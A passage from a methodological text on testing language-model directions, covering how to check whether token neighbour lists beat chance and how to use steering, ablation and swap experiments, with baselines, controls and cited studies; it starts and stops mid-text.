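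In roughly the first third of the layers, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Where it gives readable tokens, they can still be ambiguous. If *bank* comes first, you may be able to tell from the tokens below it, but not from its score, whether the vector is about money or rivers.

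## Testing whether a neighbour list is more coherent than chance

A researcher who finds a promising list of ten tokens should check how often the same procedure gives an equally good list for a direction that doesn't represent a concept. If the tokens look unrelated, she should check whether the direction orders words correctly further down the ranking.

### Comparing with random directions

The simplest baseline is to count how many random directions produce coherent lists, as Marks did. This catches patterns that also turn up in random lists. But it is too easy to beat, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction computed from activations usually lies closer to those.

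Suppose ten directions account for half the variance of GPT-2-large's activations, and they mostly separate code from prose and English from other languages. A random direction of Marks's kind has on average 10/1,280, or 0.8 per cent, of its squared length in those ten directions, while the difference between two activations has about half. The tokens nearest to that difference could easily all be code, whatever concept the researcher had in mind. The list would be more coherent than the random baseline, but so would the lists for many other pairs of activations.

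*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) dealt with this problem in experiments that pushed activations in various directions to see which pushes mattered most. One of its replacement baselines is the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations:

$$d=x_1-x_2,\qquad x_i=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations, and each $z_i$ is a vector of standard normal numbers. The mean cancels in the subtraction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from 32,000 activations.

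The choice of baseline can make a large difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with directions fixed at random. Evenly spread random directions reproduced 43 per cent of the variance in the activations, and covariance-matched random directions reproduced 57 per cent. A normal sparse autoencoder, which learns its directions, reproduced 85 per cent. Matching the covariance therefore closed a third of the gap between evenly spread random directions and learned ones.

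A stricter baseline uses the difference between two real activations. If the model stores features as directions, this difference is a combination of real features, as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* points out. For example, if you subtract an activation for a contract from one for a recipe, the nearest tokens could well be foods, so a direction that fails to beat this baseline may still be meaningful.

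The fairest comparison repeats the researcher's whole procedure with the concept taken out. For a direction built from two sets of sentences, she can shuffle the sentences between the sets. For one built from word pairs, she can substitute random pairs of words with similar frequency and grammar. If $b$ of $N$ such directions have lists at least as coherent as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

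With 100 random directions, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01, which is enough for one direction chosen in advance. A researcher who searches 200 directions and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm needs a p-value of 0.00025 or lower for each, which takes about 4,000 random directions. That is too many lists to judge by hand, so she would need an automatic score, such as the average cosine between the ten tokens after centring.

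### How many coherent lists are genuine

The share of coherent lists that are genuine also depends on how many of the directions carry a concept. Suppose 10 per cent of 200 directions carry a concept. Of those, 70 per cent give a coherent list, and so do 20 per cent of the rest. These rates are illustrative, though the 20 per cent is similar to Marks's rough estimate for random vectors.

| | Carries a concept | Carries none | Total |
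|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent list | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Incoherent list | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Only 14 of the 50 coherent lists (28 per cent) come from directions with a concept. A coherent list is 3.5 times as likely from a direction with a concept as from one without, so it raises the odds that the direction has a concept from 1:9 to 3.5:9. An incoherent list lowers the probability from 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

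Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. If only 5 per cent of the empty directions gave coherent lists, there would be 9 of them instead of 36, and 61 per cent of the coherent lists would be genuine. The share of directions that carry a concept matters just as much. If it were half, with the original error rates, 78 per cent of the coherent lists would be genuine. A direction built from good examples of a concept therefore deserves more trust than one picked out of thousands of neurons because its list looked interesting.

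### Removing the seed words

A direction built from word pairs is close to its own seed words even if the pairs have nothing in common. Take ten unrelated pairs, such as *piano*–*gravel* and *Tuesday*–*elbow*, and assume that all 20 vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Each difference then has length $\sqrt2$, so the direction is

$$d=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+-a_j^-}{\sqrt2}$$

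The ten terms are perpendicular and have length 1 before the division by 10, so $d$ has length $\sqrt{10}/10=1/\sqrt{10}$. Only one of them contains *piano*, so its dot product with $d$ is $1/(10\sqrt2)$. Dividing by the length of $d$ gives

$$\cos(a_1^+,d)=\frac{1/(10\sqrt2)}{1/\sqrt{10}}=\frac1{\sqrt{20}}\approx0.22$$

In GPT-2-large, this cosine similarity of about 0.22 is eight standard deviations above zero, while the highest among 50,257 unrelated tokens would be only about 0.12. The ten nearest tokens would therefore be exactly the ten positive seeds, including *piano* and *Tuesday*.

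With $n$ pairs, each seed's cosine with the direction is $1/\sqrt{2n}$. This falls below the chance level for a top ten only after about 51 pairs in GPT-2-large and about 165 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and few researchers use that many.

The researcher should remove the seeds from the list, along with their variants and close synonyms, and judge the direction on words that weren't used to build it. Otherwise a word can make the list just by resembling one seed. A capitalised variant with a cosine of 0.7 to one seed, and no relation to the others, has a cosine of about 0.16 with the direction. A synonym likewise related to only one seed, with a cosine of 0.5, has a cosine of 0.11 with the direction, which is still enough for the top ten in GPT-2-large.

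Critics of word analogies have raised a similar problem. The vector *king* − *man* + *woman* is supposed to be closest to *queen*, but it is often closest to *king* itself. If the three word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the result would have a cosine of 0.58 with both *king* and *woman*. The usual procedure excludes the input words, and *queen* may then rank first mainly because it was already close to *king*.

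It also helps to check the average cosine between the ten differences, which measures how similar their directions are. Nguyen and Leng show that averaging differences of equal length gives the best estimate of a concept's direction if the differences scatter around it according to a standard bell-shaped distribution for directions. But averaging them produces a direction even if they don't share one. For unrelated pairs in GPT-2-large, the average cosine should be within about 0.01 of zero. It could be higher for real pairs because of something incidental, such as word frequency, so random pairs of similar words are still the right comparison.

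### Blind judging

People who know what a direction is supposed to represent may see that concept in almost any list. A word intrusion test therefore hides the concept and asks judges to find the word that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 to evaluate topic models. In the version in *Word Equations* (2020), judges saw four of the highest-scoring words for a dimension of a word embedding, mixed with one word from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking. A random guess would find the odd word 20 per cent of the time. Judges did better when they also saw a label for the dimension, which is a good reason to withhold it.

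*SPINE* (2017) put one such question to online workers for each of 300 dimensions per model. That works for comparing models, but one question isn't enough to tell whether a particular direction is coherent. A researcher with a single direction could divide its top 40 tokens into ten groups of four and add a different intruder to each. Someone guessing would find two intruders on average and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding six or more. Ten questions also give a graded score, which partly addresses a complaint in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) that intrusion tests produce only a yes or no for each dimension.

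The intruders should match the other tokens in frequency, length, capitalisation and leading spaces. Otherwise a judge could pick the only ordinary word among four control characters, and a list of junk would pass. Lists from random directions need the same test, because some of them are coherent too. Judges should be more accurate on the concept direction's list than on these random lists, where their accuracy may be above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

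A language model can do the judging more cheaply, but it has its own biases. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions. The paper therefore put the intruder in each of the five positions in turn and required at least three correct answers. A judge that always chose the same position would get one right, and a judge that guessed at random each time would pass 6 per cent of the time.

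Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to sparse-autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Judges saw five short passages, four of which activated the feature. The human judges, Paulo and Belrose themselves, averaged 65 per cent accuracy over 56 features, and 78 per cent for passages with the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as they did, with a correlation of 0.85, but usually scored them lower. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 per cent of the time, so a weak judge could reject good features. Because the test uses passages instead of tokens, a feature could pass it and still have an unreadable neighbour list.

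### Scoring the whole ranking

A top ten ignores the other 50,000 scores. To use more of them, the researcher can choose words that express the concept and comparison words that don't, leaving out anything that helped to build the direction. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of all pairs in which the concept word scores higher:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\mathbb 1[s_i>s_j]$$

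Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of a concept word and a comparison word, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means every concept word scores higher than every comparison word.

This test can show that a direction is related to a concept even when its list of nearest tokens is unreadable. In the earlier example with 400 features per token, the concept's 30 tokens scored 1.8 standard deviations above the rest on average, but only one reached the top ten. The AUC in that example is 0.90, while an unrelated direction would typically give an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6 for 30 tokens.

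The choice of comparison words can also make a useless direction look good. Suppose a fifth of the vocabulary consists of ordinary English words, and a direction does nothing except rank them above fragments and code. Any set of ordinary words, whether about kindness or plumbing, would have an AUC of 0.90 against the full vocabulary but 0.5 against other ordinary words. A test of words about kindness should therefore compare them with other adjectives of similar frequency, and ideally with other pleasant ones.

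Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, used AUC to test 175 concepts in four models, with 50 words per concept. They used only the sign of each coordinate in a token's vector, selected the coordinates that best separated the 50 words from the rest of the vocabulary, and scored every token by how well its signs matched. The AUCs were between 0.995 and 1.000.

These scores are for the same 50 words that selected the coordinates, so they have the seed-word problem too. The average of 50 unrelated, perpendicular vectors has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them, which is seven standard deviations above chance in a model with 2,560 dimensions, so its AUC for its own words would be almost 1. Nalagatla and colleagues also tested the concepts in running text, where the average AUC was a more convincing 0.82 to 0.96.

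They also compared each concept's best single coordinate with the best coordinate for 100 random sets of 50 words. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation, the concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88. But even the random sets reached 0.63 to 0.65 at their 95th percentile, because one of several thousand coordinates will separate any 50 words to some extent.

If there are no labelled words, the shape of the distribution of scores offers a cruder test. Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$ in standard deviations above the average, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary:

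$$\text{skewness}=\frac1V\sum_i z_i^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac1V\sum_i z_i^4$$

Skewness is positive if the high scores extend further from the average than the low ones, and kurtosis is high if there are many extreme scores at either end. A normal curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and with 50,257 independent scores, chance would move them by only about 0.01 and 0.02. If 30 tokens score around eight standard deviations above the rest, skewness rises to 0.3 and kurtosis to 5.3. If the 30 score only 1.8 standard deviations above, as in the example with the AUC of 0.90, neither changes noticeably. So these statistics can detect a few extreme tokens but miss a concept that raises the scores of many tokens slightly.

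Kurtosis can also be high without a concept. If half the token vectors are twice as long as the others, dot-product scores have a kurtosis of about 4.1 for every random direction. Groups of undertrained tokens with nearly the same vector can also raise kurtosis. Random directions are therefore a better benchmark than the normal curve's values here too.

### Changing the word pairs, measure and list length

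A meaningful result should survive changes that have nothing to do with the concept. One way to check is to build two directions from separate halves of the word pairs. Suppose each pair's difference has a cosine of $c$ with the concept's true direction and is otherwise random. A direction averaged from $n$ pairs then has a cosine with the true one of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)/n}}$$

The cosine between the two halves is the square of this, with $n$ set to the number of pairs in each half.

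| Cosine of each pair with the concept | Cosine of the ten-pair direction with the concept | Cosine between directions from five pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

In the first row, the ten-pair direction is mostly noise even though every pair contains the concept, so noise can also give a real concept an unreadable list. The halves are hardly more similar than two random directions in GPT-2-large, whose similarity has a standard deviation of 0.03. The AUC for held-out words, which can be computed for each half, is a more sensitive test here because it pools the scores of many words.

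She should also switch between cosine and dot product, centre the vectors, and extend the list from 10 tokens to 30 and 100. If *tender* replaces *gentle*, the theme is still there. If all ten tokens change and no theme remains, their scores were probably near chance level, where tiny differences decide the order.

A stable list isn't necessarily about the concept. GPT-2 XL's uncentred averages for three genres all had the same five top tokens, and each half of the fantasy stories would probably have produced those five as well. Comparing the lists for several unrelated concepts reveals this kind of overlap.

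### The interpretability illusion

A pattern can also depend on which texts the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

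They then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained the top sentences for a direction or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

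Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with both random sentences and random directions. The neurons looked clearly meaningful next to the random sentences, but the random directions did just as well as the neurons, so this kind of reading couldn't distinguish a neuron from an arbitrary direction. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

They trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar to each other, but what kind of sentences they are depends on the collection. The annotators also contributed, since one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets and another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets.

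The 82 per cent is far above Marks's estimate for token lists. Sentences can share more kinds of properties than tokens can, such as topic, length and punctuation. BERT's sentence vectors also probably form larger and tighter clusters than GPT-2's token vectors.

For 1.9 per cent of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased, in all four collections. This would almost never happen by chance, so the study doesn't imply that all directions are meaningless.

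For neighbour lists, the vocabulary takes the place of the text collection. A researcher can divide it into English words, names, code and other languages, then list the ten nearest tokens from each. A direction for cold should put *freezing* near the top of the English list and *froid* near the top of the French one. If the French words are about law, the label "cold" describes only how the direction ranks English words.

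### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a harder test to sparse autoencoders by replacing the language model's weights with random numbers. They used the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description of the feature based on passages that activated it. That model then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other passages activated the feature.

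In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, though the gap was clearer in the smallest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell almost to chance. Random layers evidently preserve enough information about the input token to produce features that are easy to describe.

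Several researchers replied along these lines in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They argued that a feature for a single token gets a high score because "activates on this token" is such an easy description to test. One quoted a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which a one-layer model with random weights had features for tokens such as "span" and "file", but few other interpretable features. Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this argument. Features in random models responded to fewer different tokens than those in trained models, and the number of different tokens rose in later layers only in the trained models. Heap and colleagues also say they don't claim that trained models yield nothing more than random ones.

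*SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B. Features from the trained model did much better on most tests that used labelled concepts, though worse on one, and only slightly better on automatic descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the features could get high description scores, but they didn't reappear from one autoencoder to the next. Description scores therefore didn't distinguish the trained model from the random one, but stability did.

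Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted the autoencoder, requiring each of its directions to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting vector. The resulting features scored 0.88 for automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The researchers see this as evidence that such scores don't require meaningful directions. But a vector that meets this restriction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, which is about 29 standard deviations above chance in this model.

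Korznikov and colleagues ran a cleaner test using an autoencoder with completely fixed random directions. Its best single feature for a concept such as sentiment identified the concept with 67 to 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for a normal autoencoder and 50 per cent for guessing. They point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

Random layers could produce coherent neighbour lists too. One of Heap and colleagues' variants kept the trained token tables and randomised everything else, so its layers had learned nothing. A feature for "file" in that model would probably still have *File*, *files* and *.file* among its nearest tokens, because those vectors are already close together in the table. A researcher should therefore repeat her procedure with random layers and the original tables before concluding that a layer has learned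 a concept.

### A kindness direction, test by test

Suppose a researcher builds a kind–cruel direction from ten word pairs in GPT-2-large's token table. Each kind word has 200 equal features, one of which is kindness, and each cruel word has the opposite feature. The AUCs of 0.62 (against other pleasant words) and 0.75 (for nouns and verbs) in the results table are made-up values, and the other results follow from these assumptions.

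| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten | All seed words, with cosines of 0.23 | 0.22 for ten unrelated pairs |
| Top ten without seeds and their variants | No visible theme, highest cosine 0.12 | 0.12 by chance |
| Ten intrusion questions | 2 correct | 2 by guessing |
| Skewness and kurtosis | No visible change | Random directions |
| AUC, 30 unused kind words against 30 cruel ones | 0.86 | Highest of 1,000 random-pair directions: about 0.74 |
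| AUC, the kind words against 30 other pleasant words | 0.62 | About 5% of random-pair directions do as well |
| AUC, nouns and verbs such as *comfort* and *torture* | 0.75 | 0.5 by chance |
| Two directions from five pairs each | Cosine 0.05, AUC 0.78 for each half | Cosine 0 and AUC 0.5 by chance |

The AUC of 0.86 on unused words is strong evidence that the direction separates kind words from cruel ones. The results from the two halves support this, and the results for nouns and verbs show that the direction isn't limited to adjectives. Neither the original list of seed words nor the jumble that replaces it is grounds for accepting or rejecting the direction. The random-layer test doesn't apply, because the direction came directly from the token table.

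It is unclear whether the direction is about kindness or pleasantness in general, since an AUC of 0.62 could be luck. With 100 test words in each group instead of 30, the same AUC would be almost three standard deviations above chance. Using 100 pairs would also help, because it would raise the direction's cosine with the true one from 0.30 to 0.71. Even then, only about one of the 30 unused kind words would appear in the top ten.

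## Testing whether the model uses the direction

The kindness direction separated kind words from cruel ones. That tells us how the words are arranged in the token table, but not whether the model does anything with the arrangement. Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | The direction separates new examples of the concept from counterexamples |
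| The direction affects the output | Changing the model's vectors along it changes the output more than comparable changes do |
| The model relies on the direction in ordinary use | Changes no larger than the differences between ordinary texts produce or remove the behaviour |

An AUC or a probe's accuracy supports only the first claim. Steering, which adds the direction to the model's vectors during a run, can support the second, but people often treat it as evidence for the third too.

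### Adding, removing and swapping

Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one layer and position, and $\hat d$ the direction scaled to length 1. The vector's value along the direction is $h\cdot\hat d$. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat d$$

Removing the direction usually means setting the vector's value along it to zero, as MW and JB did with the letter probes at $k=1$. But zero isn't always neutral. Suppose the value averages 8 on texts about kindness and 5 on other texts, because both averages include the shared mean. Zero would then be outside the usual range for either group, so setting the value to 5 is a better way to remove the concept.

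Swapping takes the value from another text. To give text A the value from text B, the researcher computes

$$h_A'=h_A+(h_B\cdot\hat d-h_A\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

If A's value is 5 and B's is 8, the swap adds $3\hat d$ to A's vector and changes nothing perpendicular to the direction. The two texts should differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) call a swap installation when it brings in the value that goes with the behaviour, and removal when it takes that value away. Both values come from real texts, so a swap is a better test of ordinary use than adding $40\hat d$, but the altered vector as a whole may still be one that no text would produce.

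### Controls

Any large enough change to a vector can alter what the model writes, so each intervention needs a comparison of the same size.

| Intervention | Random control | Strengths to try |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Add a random direction at the same length | From zero to beyond the natural range, with both signs |
| Removing | Subtract a random vector as long as the removed component | Part of the component, then all of it; one layer, then every layer |
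| Swapping | Make an equally large change along a random direction | Half the gap between the two texts, then the whole gap |

Removing the vector's component along a random direction is not a sufficient control for removing the concept's component, because the two removals can change the vector by very different amounts. In GPT-2-large, the component along a random direction is typically only 2.8 per cent of the vector's length. If the concept's component is 20 per cent, removing it changes the vector about seven times as much.

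Swaps allow two more checks. Swapping values between two texts that both lack the concept should have little effect, and copying the whole vector shows the largest effect a swap at that position could have. With all three interventions, the researcher should also measure unrelated damage, such as how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary text or answering questions on other subjects.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls on Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. When they asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. They took the output vector for an opening brace, subtracted the one for the marker, and added the result in layers 20 to 25. The markers always appeared below a strength of 2.5 and never appeared above 3.5, while the answers remained correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length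 removed the markers, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant token pairs.

This was an easy case, however, because the direction came from the two tokens the model was choosing between, and the researchers added it near the end of a 26-layer model, where it raises the brace's score almost directly.

As with neighbour lists, random directions can be too weak a comparison. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that Llama responded selectively to the steering vector for a task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. Researchers should therefore also test directions built in the same way for unrelated concepts.

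Steering changes both the angle and the length of a vector. If $\alpha\hat d$ is perpendicular to $h$ and twice as long, their sum is 2.24 times as long as $h$ and has a cosine of 0.89 with the direction and 0.45 with the original vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* found that seven language models represent concepts mainly in the angle, but that length still affects how stable steering is. Two methods that turn a vector by the same angle can therefore have different results, so the strength $\alpha$ alone does not fully describe an intervention.

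### Moving a word along one axis

Kozlowski and colleagues kept the length fixed. They took a word's vector $w$ from the embedding matrix, moved it along one of their 28 axes by 0.35 of its length, and restored the original length:

$$w'=\lVert w\rVert\,\frac{w\pm0.35\,\lVert w\rVert\,\hat d}{\big\lVert\,w\pm0.35\,\lVert w\rVert\,\hat d\,\big\rVert}$$

If the word's vector starts at right angles to the axis, this turns it by 19 degrees. Its cosine with the axis then has an absolute value of 0.33, while its cosine with the original vector is still 0.94. Kozlowski and colleagues chose this amount because preliminary tests suggested that it preserved the word's basic meaning and kept the output coherent.

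The shift is large, but it only moves a neutral word about as far along the axis as the positive seed words are. Those words have a cosine of about 0.22 with their axis if the seed vectors are all perpendicular, as calculated earlier, and about 0.37 if the ten differences between opposites have an average cosine of 0.2 with each other.

They then asked the model whether it associated the word more with, for example, *kind* or *cruel*, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

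$$\text{score}=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{p(a_j^+)}{p(a_j^+)+p(a_j^-)}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the two words in pair $j$. They asked the question with the words in both orders and averaged the results. After each shift, they also measured the effects on the model's answers for the other axes.

The side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes. For instance, moving *winter* towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate *winter* with kindness. In the smallest Gemma-3 model, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. They were weaker but still substantial in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and followed the same pattern.

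The geometry suggests why. If a second axis $\hat g$ has a cosine of $\rho$ with the first, and the word is neutral on both, a positive shift gives

$$\cos(w',\hat g)=\frac{0.35\,\rho}{\sqrt{1+0.35^2}}\approx0.33\,\rho$$

Many pairs of axes had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, so shifting the word along the first axis would move it 10% to 30% as far along the second. Many other pairs had cosines below 0.05, so the word would barely move along the second axis. These pairs are a partial control, because general disruption from the shift should affect them too.

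### One direction and several concepts

The side effects make it hard to say that the kind–cruel direction represents kindness alone. They could arise because the shift also moves the word along another axis, as in the calculation, or because the model infers one quality from another, as people do when they assume that beautiful things are good. The link with cosine fits both explanations, because axes that people associate with each other also tend to have higher cosines.

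One way to find out would be to subtract the second axis from the first before shifting the word:

$$d_\perp=\hat d-\rho\,\hat g$$

At $\rho=0.3$, this keeps 95 per cent of the direction's length. If moving *winter* along the remaining beautiful–ugly direction still made it seem kinder, inference would be the more likely explanation.

We can also check whether moving words along the kind–cruel direction changes answers about kindness more than answers about anything else. If answers about good and bad change just as much, "pleasantness" is a better label for the direction, even though all the seed words were about kindness and cruelty.

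Different directions can also have the same effect. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the vector $h$ to the model's output scores. If $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

so small steps along $v$ and $v+v_0$ change the output equally. But their neighbour lists can be completely different. If $v_0$ is twice as long as $v$ and perpendicular to both $v$ and its nearest tokens, it reduces those tokens' cosines by 55 per cent. A cosine of 0.10 becomes 0.045, which is below the chance cutoff for a top ten in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A readable list can thus become unreadable with almost no change in what the direction does.

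Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this algebra to argue that we can't identify a unique direction for a concept from a behavioural effect. Their experiments are less convincing. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as formality and found little difference in the output. Adding such a vector to a steering vector of length 10 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect little difference.

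They also compared steering vectors with the directions along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two were 123 degrees apart but gave similar outputs. However, the outputs would also be similar if both vectors had hardly any effect.

### Why successful steering does not show natural use

Che and Li studied a sparse-autoencoder feature that tends to be active when Gemma 2 2B reads a name it doesn't know. When they added the feature's direction to the residual stream, the model declined to answer 79 per cent of questions about unknown names, up from 33 per cent. But the vector they added was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

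When they instead set the feature to a high but natural value at the end of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. A value beyond any they had observed raised the share by 12 points. The effect therefore came mostly from values the feature doesn't normally take.

They ran a similar test on a feature for known names. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used something's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole vector from the common-name question into the alias question recovered almost all of this gain, so the information was present at that position, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it.

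Shih and colleagues found a similar gap for function vectors. They compared prompts containing correctly answered examples with prompts in which they had shuffled the answers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering by a natural amount had very little effect. Replacing the activation vector at the steering layer with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing it at every remaining layer. They tested only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it.

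They also give an example of a model using an edited value. They trained a version of Qwen to track a changing state by writing it down after each move, and altered the internal vector for one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the altered value in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for equivalent random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which wouldn't have happened if the edit merely favoured one answer.

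Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered vector will almost surely differ from every vector that a prompt can produce. This alone is a limited objection to steering, because prompts produce only separate points in a continuous space, and even a tiny shift would almost surely miss them all. The distance to the nearest vector that a prompt can produce matters more, and their searches in three models found no prompts that came close.

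Successful steering doesn't show where a model stores a concept. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used a probe to choose the 16 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a standard steering method, steering these heads worked much better than steering random heads. But when they optimised the edits for each set, random heads often worked just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads even worked that well individually, although none of the five was good at distinguishing true from false. Optimised edits have more freedom than a fixed concept direction, so these results don't show that all directions are equivalent.

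### When installing and removing disagree

Che and Li measured how much of the natural difference between paired texts each swap accounted for. In a third test, they edited an earlier point in the model to disrupt the behaviour, restored the direction's natural value, and measured how much of the behaviour returned.

| Direction or features | Installing | Removing | Putting back |
|---|---|---|---|
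| Singular or plural subject, 147 features, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Known or unknown name, direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| Known or unknown name, direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |
| Unknown name, single feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% | Not tested |

The first row is strong evidence that a model naturally uses a whole set of features, though the model was very small. The effects of the swaps in the last row could be due to chance.

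The middle rows could arise if a model has two directions that signal an unknown name. If either signal is enough to make the model decline to answer, installing the signal in one direction makes it decline, but removing it from only one changes nothing. If the model needs both signals to decline, removing one stops it declining, but installing only one does nothing. Llama resembles the first case and Gemma the second. Llama isn't a perfect match, because putting the direction back should have restored most of the behaviour but restored only about a quarter.

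It also matters where the direction is removed. Che and Li built a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to zero at one layer and token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered the rate by 45. So a model may still use a direction even if removing it at one point has little effect.

### Why failed steering does not show absence

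Steering that works in one model may fail in another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in *Steering off Course*. They tested function vectors on 11 tasks, such as translation and giving opposites, and compared the results with the accuracy each model reached when given five examples.

With default settings, function vectors reached 90 per cent of that accuracy in only 20 per cent of model-task combinations. Trying more strengths and different numbers of attention heads raised this to 52 per cent, so a researcher who used only the defaults would have missed a working vector in about a third of the combinations. The 52 per cent is somewhat inflated because it uses the best result from many settings on only 50 test words. Task vectors, a related method that replaces the whole residual-stream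 vector at one layer, reached the same level in 35 per cent of combinations.

The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture but found no clear pattern. Their vectors represent tasks, so the percentages may not apply to concept directions, but they show why one failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction.

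A model may also have information that steering can't make it use. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) had Gemma 2 models judge which of two round objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. Written instructions led to more accurate judgements than three types of steering did. The models must have had the relevant information, since they could use it when asked.

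In Galeone and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, probes perfectly separated questions about real and invented things from layer 5 onwards. The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction built by subtracting confident opening words from cautious ones, such as *Unfortunately*, reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. Detecting that a thing is invented evidently required a different direction from making the model say so.

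### Combining the list with the intervention

A direction can steer a model even when its top tokens are hard to read. The top tokens for the function vector for translating into French, for example, were mostly fragments. The top tokens for Galeone and colleagues' difference of averages were also semantically mixed. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites research that found interpretability to be only a weak guide to usefulness for steering.

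A test of the effect also has to measure more than whether the model writes the listed tokens. Adding any direction near the end of the model promotes that direction's top output tokens. If *gentle* and *generous* top the list, getting the model to write those words by steering is therefore weak evidence that it uses the direction. A change in how the model describes people or answers questions about kindness would be better evidence.

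In the table, "effect" means a change in the expected behaviour that is larger than the controls produce, without serious unrelated damage.

| | Effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
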